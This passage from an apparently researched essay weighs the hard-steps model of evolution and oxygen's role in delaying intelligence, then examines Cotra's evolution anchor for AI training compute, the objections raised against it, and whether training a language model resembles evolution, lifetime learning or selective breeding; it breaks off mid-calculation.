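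The origin of life is the transition for which the evidence of speed has improved most. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. Kipping had earlier derived minimum odds in favour of a fast origin over a slow one, allowing for the selection effect. With these dates, they equal the lifespan of the biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear:

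5.304 / (2 × 0.204) = 13

Someone who began by thinking life was equally likely to start quickly or slowly in conditions like Earth's should now be at least 93% confident that it starts quickly. Kipping warns that the new date may turn out to be wrong and that such conditions may be rare.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to see what could have delayed intelligence if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astronomers, reply that Earth's environment could have delayed it. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each transition happened once the environment allowed it.

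Their main example is oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis began to accumulate permanently. It settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. Open fires need about 88%. So humans could not have lived on Earth for long during roughly the first 91% of its history. The ancestors of eukaryotes needed far less, perhaps 0.001 to 0.4% of today's level, but even that may not have been available until oxygen began to accumulate.

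On this account, humans appeared late because the conditions they need appeared late. In an earlier test of a similar idea, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. This made fast transitions much more probable. But they still assigned over 60% of the probability to rates at which intelligence had less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving, because a short wait on a planet where intelligence did evolve doesn't rule out a very rare step.

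Carter's formula gives a different result when applied only to the period since oxygen reached nearly its present level. About 0.4 billion years have passed since then and 1 to 1.86 billion remain, which implies between 0.2 and 0.4 hard steps. If there was exactly one hard step in that period, the chance of completing it this early, given that it was completed at all, is 18 to 29%. With two, the chance of completing both this early falls to between 3 and 8%. The dates therefore count somewhat against several hard steps between early vertebrates and humans, the stretch that matters most to engineers. They don't rule out a single step, which could have been arbitrarily hard.

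The explanation that major transitions had to wait for the right environment also has gaps, because the timing so far doesn't show that they followed promptly once conditions allowed. The oldest firm evidence of eukaryotes is between 1.6 and 1.9 billion years old, so they appeared at least 300 million years after oxygen first accumulated. By some estimates, there was also enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. Some other condition may have been missing.

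Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen almost inevitably builds up in the air once photosynthesis produces it. They accept that if those models are wrong and the buildup depended on luck, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with geological steps in place of biological ones. They describe their proposal as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have refuted his.

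### Why an easy step might happen only once

Biologists often infer that a transition was improbable because it happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for a unique origin.

A transition that seems to have happened only once may also have happened in other lineages that died out. Plants and algae photosynthesise with structures descended from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. There are three known species of photosynthetic *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

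The other explanation is that the first lineage to succeed prevented others from following. It may have taken the resources a newcomer would need, or changed the environment so much that the transition couldn't happen again. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life had begun. Humans may similarly have displaced other species close to human-level intelligence, including Neanderthals.

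Both explanations weaken the inference that a transition was improbable if it happened only once, but neither shows that it was easy. *Paulinella* was already a eukaryote when it acquired its structures, so it isn't evidence of how hard it was for eukaryotes to evolve. And if lineages vanished without trace, there could have been any number of earlier successes, including none.

### Many paths to the same function

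Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, look for positive evidence that transitions were easy by counting how often each function has evolved. If a function depends on a very improbable event, it should rarely appear twice. If it only has to wait for certain conditions, it should appear reliably once they are met, usually by similar means. If many different combinations of changes can produce it, which they call the Many Paths model, it should evolve repeatedly by different means.

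Bains and Schulze-Makuch find that many of life's major innovations evolved more than once. Organisms have evolved at least two, and perhaps four, unrelated ways of capturing energy from light. Image-forming vision evolved at least ten times, and multicellular life arose in many separate groups. They also count intelligence, because it evolved separately in distant groups of animals. They conclude that complex, animal-like life is very likely wherever life exists and has enough time and energy. They leave open how likely the origin of life and technological intelligence are, and are less sure about oxygen-producing photosynthesis.

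Bains and Schulze-Makuch's argument depends heavily on how broadly they define a function. Capturing light evolved more than once, but splitting water to produce oxygen evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, and large animals needed the oxygen. They also argue that complex organisms became possible because genes in eukaryotes are switched off by default, which makes it easier to add new ones without disturbing the rest. They say it is unclear whether this arrangement was a lucky accident, but they leave it out of their final list of possible exceptions, so their confidence about complex life seems too high.

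When a trait evolves repeatedly, several lineages have completed a path to it. That is better evidence than a large number of conceivable paths, because Chatterjee and colleagues showed that having many paths helps little if each requires a long search without reward. But, as with neurons, repeated evolution can't show how hard it was to evolve something that all those lineages inherited, such as eukaryotic cells.

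### Replies and possible tests

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites the criticism by Mills and colleagues when defending a simple model of how civilisations spread, noting that a more complex model relied on a disputed assumption about evolution.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue for a smaller number of hard steps. They say the genetic code was difficult to evolve because a cell needs machinery to read its genes, but the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery, so the code and the machinery had to develop together. They think symbolic language posed a similar problem. Using models from game theory, they argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition.

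This argument doesn't depend on when or how often a transition occurred, so pointing to lost lineages or the late rise of oxygen doesn't rebut it. But Prokopenko and colleagues present it as a conjecture, and a narrow path in a simplified model doesn't show how probable the real transition was. If they are right about language, human intelligence was hard for evolution to reach, but engineers would still have an advantage because they can train systems on existing languages.

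Evidence from Earth could help decide between the accounts. Mills and colleagues want researchers to establish what oxygen, temperature, nutrients and other conditions each transition required, and when Earth first met those requirements. Their account would gain support if transitions regularly followed soon afterwards, but long delays would count against it. They also suggest that some puzzling fossils from before 540 million years ago might belong to separate lineages that resembled eukaryotes. Confirming this would show that the transition to eukaryotes, or something close to it, happened more than once.

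A second independent example of a transition would also change Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result, because it would rule out extremely long expected waits for that transition. An earlier date for a transition would usually change the result much less. Even if eukaryotes dated from three billion years ago, the expected wait for them could still be more than a trillion years. They estimate that evidence of life within five million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that the origin of life isn't extremely rare.

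Red dwarfs are small stars that can last a trillion years. If planets around them were as suitable for life as Earth, the hard steps would have far more time there, and most observers should orbit a red dwarf. Since we don't, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that red dwarfs are less hospitable to complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. Climate models and telescopes could test this prediction.

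Telescopes may soon be able to compare the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is hard, signs of life should be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should show signs of life but few should have much oxygen. If neither is hard, and the geological changes are also likely, oxygen should be common on older planets. But an oxygen-rich atmosphere wouldn't show whether brains or human-level intelligence had evolved. Astronomers would need to find signs of technology for that. Mills and colleagues expect such signs to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps.

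## The evolution anchor: how much computation the search took

The dates of life's transitions show when evolution reached each stage, but not how much searching it did on the way. One version of Shulman and Bostrom's argument depends on that amount, because engineers who hope to produce intelligence by running mutation and selection on computers need to know how large a computer that would take. Later forecasters used the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history as a guide to how much computation it might take to train advanced AI by any method. They call this figure the evolution anchor.

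Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A computer's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Halving the time allowed for a job doubles the rate it needs but doesn't change the total FLOP. The two best-known estimates of evolution's computation look much further apart than they are because one is a rate and the other is a total.

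### Rerunning evolution in a year

Shulman and Bostrom begin their estimate by leaving out most of life. They exclude the world's 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells because engineers who have electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. If the important ideas for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, only animals with neurons matter. And since testing a brain design probably means running the brain, they count neurons rather than animals.

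Shulman and Bostrom start with the roughly 10^19 insects alive at any time. They give each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because many small insects have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, and they add a factor of ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

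The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation needs. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did:

rate = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate for a one-year rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, with groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s |
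| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. A lower end of 10^31 would require simulating a neuron with only one operation every thousand seconds.

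Shulman and Bostrom say that even a century of progress in computing would not close the gap, and the corrected figure fits this conclusion better than the published one. When they wrote, the fastest computer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take almost exactly a century to get from 10^16 to the published figure of 10^31, and about 120 years to get to the corrected figure of 10^34.

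A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, however long the rerun lasts.

Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need much less computation than evolution did. Natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can stay stuck at a local optimum that a person would notice and avoid. An engineer could also test a design without simulating its whole life. But they found no good basis for estimating how much less computation engineers would need. They thought the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and their argument that evolutionary algorithms will soon produce AI depends on which it is.

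### Ten thousand operations per worm

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could afford it.

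Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the derivation in full. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds. As a typical ancestor, she takes a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumes that each one's nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s. So

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

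10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra doesn't add the larger animals because she thinks those with the biggest brains contribute about as much computation in total as those with the smallest. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is slightly less than the worms' total, and there were no people for nearly all of the period.

Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low end, converted to a total, is only three times Cotra's figure. The match is partly accidental, because they reach 10^25 FLOP/s by multiplying 10^25 neurons by one operation per second, the least computationally demanding model in their range. With their simple single-neuron model, their total would be a thousand times larger. But neither calculation uses any fact about AI, so it isn't surprising that eight years of progress in machine learning didn't change the answer.

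The evolution anchor was one of six in Cotra's report. Anson Ho's summary for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the median and weight of each:

| Anchor | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
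| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The neural network anchors all start from a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped, which is up to about 15 minutes for the short horizon and up to about 32 years for the long one. The genome anchor gives the model as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra put the lifetime anchor much higher than the roughly 10^24 FLOP a brain does in 32 years, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

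Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The evolution anchor, with its 10% weight, was both one guess about how much computation training would take and a soft upper bound on that amount. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that if human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should need no more computation than evolution did.

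### Objections and their sizes

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main objections and worked out, where they could, what each would do to the figure of 10^41 FLOP.

| Objection or alternative | Raised by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation needs an environment | Nuño Sempere | adds 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or more |
| The environment needs atomic detail | the blogger Meandering Moose | 10^60 FLOP |
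| Earth may have been lucky | Ege Erdil | up to 10^47 FLOP |
| Sunlight limits all computation on Earth | Ege Erdil | 10^45 FLOP |
| The same, with the efficiency of a human brain or body | Ahuja and Schmidt | at most 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Evolution also searched for brain architectures | Jennifer Lin | higher, no figure |
| Evolution searches inefficiently | Marius Hobbhahn | lower, with the weight cut to 3% |
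| New methods will make the comparison irrelevant | Eliezer Yudkowsky | discard the anchors |

Sempere objected that neurons need something to respond to. A computer that trains the Go program AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as the network, and a computer that reran evolution would have to work out what happened to each animal. Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and suggested a range from the video game Minecraft, which takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a simulation of the whole Earth.

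Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation it would take to run Minecraft, or an existing simulation of the atmosphere, for the whole period. The atmosphere simulation, the larger of the two, would add less than one part in a hundred billion to Cotra's total. But that covers only one world, and the anchor includes 10^21 worms. If each worm needed an environment that took as much computation as one game of Minecraft, the environments would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP in total, fifty million times as much as the worms' neurons. The size of the correction therefore depends mostly on how many animals can share one simulation.

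Meandering Moose's figure comes from simulating every atom in ten billion people, then multiplying by a million for all other life and its surroundings. Nobody has derived the factor of a million, and Ahuja and Schmidt also think one operation per atom per second is far too few. But it is hard to see why evolving a brain would require atomic detail. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a faithful copy of nature. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world that might be enough. They gave up because they realised that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have needed, and the anchor's appeal was that it rested on what had happened.

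Lin's objection concerns architecture, the plan by which the parts of a network connect. Engineers in 2020 usually fixed the architecture before training, whereas evolution varied it, and a brain's connections also change during its lifetime. Lin suggested defining the range of brain designs that evolution could explore and calculating how much computation various search methods would need to find a human brain in it. The computation needed to try every design would be an upper limit. But nobody knows how to specify that range, and as with the combination lock, the limit could be vastly higher than what a search that keeps partial successes would need.

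### A correction for luck

Because of the selection effect, Cotra's total may count only the computation used in a lucky success. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, a fair estimate of the computation needed should somehow include the failures.

In the median scenario of economist Robin Hanson's model of how civilisations spread, there is one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets. Adding up the computation on all those planets would raise the anchor to 10^61 FLOP. Erdil's correction is at most a factor of a million because he adopted AI researcher John Schulman's point that many separate searches are much less useful than one long one.

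Under the hard-steps formula, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so a search that lasts k times as long is about k^n times as likely to succeed. With six hard steps, Hanson's best estimate, a search on one planet would have to last about 2,000 times as long to make up for odds of one in 10^20. For the same odds, it would have to last about five million times as long with three steps, but only about fifty times as long with twelve. The correction is therefore smaller if there were more hard steps and the overall odds are held fixed.

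Erdil also gives a reason for making no correction. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in the last 10 million years, and hard steps come hundreds of millions of years apart, then probably none of those abilities required a hard step. This is plausible, but a single hard step could still be recent even if the average gap is that long. And if the abilities are all that recent, about 98% of the time Cotra counts contributed nothing specific to intelligence, which would also undermine the anchor.

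### Counting sunlight instead of neurons

Erdil's other estimate starts from the Earth's energy budget instead of a count of animals. That budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, nearly all of it from the Sun. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy is enough for about 10^47 erasures.

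Erdil then made four deductions:

- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two or three because each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real physical systems work far above the minimum energy
- two or three because most of the energy did nothing for evolution

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total could be as low as 10^43 if all the deductions are at their largest, or as high as 10^46 if they are all at their smallest.

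Ahuja and Schmidt thought the Landauer limit was too generous even after these deductions. They instead used the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and then the rate for a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. They regard both as upper bounds because most organisms should process information less efficiently than people. Cotra's estimate exceeds them by factors of about two and five, which are trivial at this level of precision.

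The agreement depends on how much of the energy one assigns to computation, so it is less independent than it looks. With Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP corresponds to using only about one part in three million of that energy for computation. That fraction is much harder to establish than the amount of sunlight.

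### Rejecting the comparison

Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, gave the anchor a weight of 3%. He didn't dispute Cotra's arithmetic, but he thought evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the computation they use is a poor guide to how much engineers will need.

Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that all such anchors are useless. In his view, large advances come from new kinds of algorithm, so knowing how much computation intelligence would take with 2020 methods does not help estimate how much it would take with methods nobody has invented yet. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the approach to a Victorian scientist's attempt to predict spaceships from the growing size of ocean-going ships. Carl Shulman and others replied that better algorithms tend to arrive soon after the computing power that makes them practical,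 so a forecast based on computation already includes much of their effect.

### What training runs have used

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic has published some information. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some at the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less", and notes a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, cautions that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

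Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', though it can't see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

A run of 10^26 FLOP is one part in 10^15 of the evolution anchor. But Cotra's figures are for 2020 algorithms, and a FLOP now achieves more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026), a retrospective on the whole report, gives an estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Over six years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 730, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020.

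A narrower measurement gives a smaller gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published methods and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined factor is about 44, though it may not apply to the largest models. By this factor, 10^26 FLOP today would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020.

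Either way, the largest of these Claude runs come close to the lifetime anchor or pass it, but remain at least twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. No AI system has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so nobody knows how much computation transformative AI needs. But these models are capable enough that it is hard to believe the amount is anything like 10^41 FLOP.

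### Why the forecast was late

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which Alexander thinks is about twenty years too late. He attributes the error mainly to her forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed a slower rate, about 1.3 a year, because she suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow task. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on difficult ones.

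Cotra's numbers implied that effective compute, the computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6 times a year. The figures that Alexander takes from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7 times. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective compute had grown from there at a constant rate, it would reach three of the anchors in these years:

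| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Evolution, 10^41 FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |

Growth is unlikely to stay constant for that long, and in Cotra's model prices and spending level off. Still, at the faster rate, replacing the medium-horizon anchor with the evolution anchor multiplies the computation required by three million but delays the date by only six years. Switching between the two growth rates moves the evolution anchor's date by fifteen years.

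Alexander similarly concludes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only the plausible middle one would hardly have changed the forecast. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's sunlight figure, not Cotra's.) This cancellation helps defend the forecast, but it also means that the evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to it, and it isn't evidence for either extreme guess. The method's figure for evolution comes almost entirely from worms, which is a reason to look harder at its other figures.

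In the retrospective, Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did, but thinks the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared by February 2026, since performance still improved predictably with computation. The main candidate for that paradigm is test-time compute, which lets a model work longer before it answers, but Alexander considers it too small a change to count. That is debatable, because test-time compute improved what models could do without a matching increase in training computation, the quantity Cotra's model measured.

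One of Alexander's readers, David Schneider-Joseph, found a problem that correcting the growth rate doesn't fix. Alexander reported it in *Open Thread 422* and wondered whether everyone had missed it. Cotra had estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. Most of her evidence had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so it would have supported nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms improve several-fold every year, that estimate can't be right for all of those years, and the comparisons don't show that it is right for 2020.

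The evolution anchor has the same weakness as an estimate of how much computation the algorithms of 2020 would need. It is less vulnerable as an upper bound, because an upper bound still holds when the computation actually needed falls.

### Operations are not trials

10^41 FLOP is probably correct as an upper limit. It was never very informative, because it allowed for any amount of computation from that of a present-day training run to a million billion times more. The anchor also has a deeper problem with what it counts, which becomes clearer if we separate the number of trials from the computation each trial takes.

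Suppose a nematode lives for ten days, or about 10^6 seconds. Then 10^16 seconds contain 10^10 generations of 10^21 worms, and

10^31 worms × 10^10 FLOP per worm = 10^41 FLOP

The computer scientist Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and the number of worms falls within that range. Selection acts on births and deaths, so the first factor describes the size of the search. The second is the computation a worm does while finding food and avoiding danger. If every worm had lived twice as long, with the same number of generations, the anchor would double, although selection would have had no more variants to choose from.

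A given amount of computation doesn't guarantee a result. Sempere found the anchor persuasive because he thought that using as much computation as evolution did would very probably produce something as intelligent as a human. That is reasonable for a rerun that reproduces evolution's starting point and rewards, provided Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky, but it is false for searches in general. A computer that used 10^41 FLOP to search a flat fitness landscape could fail as completely as the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

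The evolution anchor puts an upper limit on the computation needed to produce intelligence only if evolution could produce it without extraordinary luck, and the anchor is not evidence that it could. The anchor also doesn't explain how training runs have achieved so much with far less computation than evolution used. Part of the difference must come from gradient descent, which gets more guidance from each trial than natural selection does, but part comes from the models' training text, which people wrote with brains that evolution had already produced.

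## Training a language model: which part of evolution it resembles

Training runs have needed far less computation than evolution used, partly because models learn from text written by people. Another reason may be that training involves less work. Evolution produced brains that can learn, each brain then learned for a lifetime, and people passed on some of what they had learned. If training resembles only one of these stages, evolution's success at the others is little evidence of what training will achieve.

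Writers on AI have proposed three comparisons, and each leads to different expectations about capabilities:

| Training resembles | The trained model corresponds to | The ability to learn comes from | Expected capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | An evolved organism | The search | Powerful abilities that nobody designed, if the search can reach them |
| Learning within a lifetime | An educated adult | Engineers, who write the training code | Whatever the engineers' learning method can extract from its data |
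| Selective breeding | A domestic animal | The stock the breeder starts with | Fast gains in whatever people reward, within the limits of the stock |

### Training as evolution

Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, describes training as a search through the possible settings of a network's weights. Most settings produce nothing useful, just as most ways of wiring a brain would, but a few produce capable minds. Nobody could test them all, so the training program adjusts the settings in small steps that improve the fit to the data. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent", because both improve a design through small local changes.

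On this view, engineers build the search without knowing what it will find, and larger searches, with more weights and more data, should find smarter minds. This comparison is the basis for step 7 of the argument from evolution, the claim that training should usually produce intelligence or other powerful capabilities.

Arthur supports this comparison by classifying gradient descent as cumulative selection. Each update uses a random sample of training examples, which supplies variation. Weights usually change quickly when they are far from a good solution, because the loss is steep there, and slowly when they are near one, so good settings last longer.

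The classification is a little strained. A setting can also last because the network is on a flat part of the loss landscape, where it performs badly but has no slope to follow. And plain gradient descent doesn't test a change before keeping it. The program calculates a change that should help and makes it, even if the network then does worse on other examples. "Training keeps the changes that work" is therefore a loose description, though over many updates the result is usually much the same as if it were true.

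### Training as learning within a lifetime

Byrnes (2021) rejects this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason about practically any subject.) Byrnes's example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The code that trains and runs the program corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to a person's learning over a lifetime, and the trained program corresponds to an adult. The only counterpart to natural selection is the engineers who wrote the code.

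The history of the field is one reason to prefer this comparison. People invented and programmed all the well-known learning methods, and automated searches at most adjusted a few of their settings. Byrnes thinks this is because automated search is best at producing things that take little computation to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning methods, by contrast, rest on a few general principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

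A search for a learning method would also be very slow, because each candidate would have to learn from scratch before it could be judged. Byrnes expects that an early version of a human-like method would need at least weeks or months to do this, and perhaps more than a year. At one trial a year, a programmer would see about forty results in a career. Programmers would therefore study each result and work out what to change, rather than rely on blind search.

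If Byrnes is right, evolution's success at finding a brain that learns is not evidence that gradient descent could do the same, because engineers do that part of the search. In this view, a model's capabilities depend on whether engineers have found a good enough learning method, and on the model's size, its reward and what it learns from. Byrnes argues that GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the network design it uses.

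Language models don't fit the comparison perfectly, however. The connections in a person's brain keep changing as they learn while solving a problem, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model answers a question using those weights and the text it is given. It can still learn a new task from a few examples in that text, so gradient descent has produced a learner of sorts that nobody programmed. Byrnes acknowledges this about GPT-3 but doesn't think this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

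Byrnes thought the comparison with evolution might hold in one scenario, where training produces a model that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can then extend it indefinitely with no further training. Byrnes doubted that this would happen. A model that already knows what is in a textbook gains nothing from being able to learn it, so the more knowledge training puts into the weights, the less it rewards the ability to learn. Engineers would also need two solutions to the problem of learning, one in the training code and one inside the model.

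That assessment dates from 2021. Models now solve much harder problems with fixed weights, often by working through them at length in text, so they come closer to this scenario than GPT-3 did. They still acquire most of their knowledge in a way that resembles lifetime learning.

### Training as selective breeding

Arthur uses selective breeding to answer the objection that gradient descent isn't cumulative selection because the gradient biases its variation. A breeder also steers the process, yet breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, although nobody would call it natural selection. This answer is only partly convincing, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but doesn't influence which mutations arise, whereas a gradient determines the change itself.

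The comparison works better for the role of people. A breeder decides which traits to favour and what conditions the animals live in, much as a company decides which text a model reads and which tasks earn a reward. Companies want capable models and can reward ability directly, whereas crocodiles and guppies probably had little to gain overall from larger brains.

Breeding can be fast, as it was with the guppies, but only because the starting population already carries the necessary variation. People bred herding dogs from wolves, which could already hunt in groups. This is evidence of what selection can do when it starts with wolves, but not of how hard it was for wolves to evolve in the first place.

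A base language model, trained only to predict text, is the closest equivalent to the wolf. Further training on tasks then favours some of its behaviours over others. If the comparison holds, we should expect quick gains in abilities the base model already shows in some form, and much slower progress on abilities it lacks.

### Comparing the mechanisms

The comparisons can't all be equally good, and the differences are easiest to see one mechanism at a time.

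| | Natural selection | Learning in a brain | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome of less than 1 GB | Over 100 trillion connections in the human neocortex | Up to trillions of weights |
| Source of changes | Random mutation | Disputed, perhaps something like a gradient | A computed gradient |
| Feedback | Survival and number of offspring | Continual, throughout life | After every batch of examples |
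| What happens to the changes | Offspring inherit them | Lost at death, except for what others have learned | They stay in the weights, which people can copy |

#### Random mutations and computed gradients

Random mutation and gradient descent are closer mathematically than they look. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points to an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s for the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

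Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, W̄ is average fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is the direction in which the logarithm of fitness rises most steeply. G describes how much heritable variation the population has in each trait and how the traits vary together. The population moves toward higher fitness, even though mutations are not directed that way, because individuals who happen to vary in the right direction leave more offspring. G plays the same role as the step size in gradient descent.

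Grimmer proves that ordinary gradient descent on random batches faithfully simulates an evolving population with the right amount of random drift added. That amount depends on the mutation rate and on how the variation within the simulated population changes. The proof assumes asexual reproduction and genomes made of continuously varying numbers, not DNA letters. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, needs a small change first because its momentum carries over part of earlier updates. Elmore and *Genes did misalignment first* both cite an earlier proof of equivalence by Oly Sourbut, which also depends on simplifying assumptions.

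These results support Elmore's claim that the two processes move in similar directions, but they don't show that the processes are equally efficient or operate on the same landscape. In Lande's equation, a population with no heritable variation in some direction can't move that way, however steep the slope, whereas gradient descent can adjust any weight that has a slope.

A simple calculation shows how much a computed gradient saves. Suppose a program makes a small random change to all the weights of a network at once and keeps the change only if the error falls. In a space with N dimensions, a random direction has only a small part, typically about 1/√N of its length, along the slope. Half the changes go the wrong way and the program discards them, so the average progress per trial, compared with a gradient step of the same length, is

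0.4 / √N

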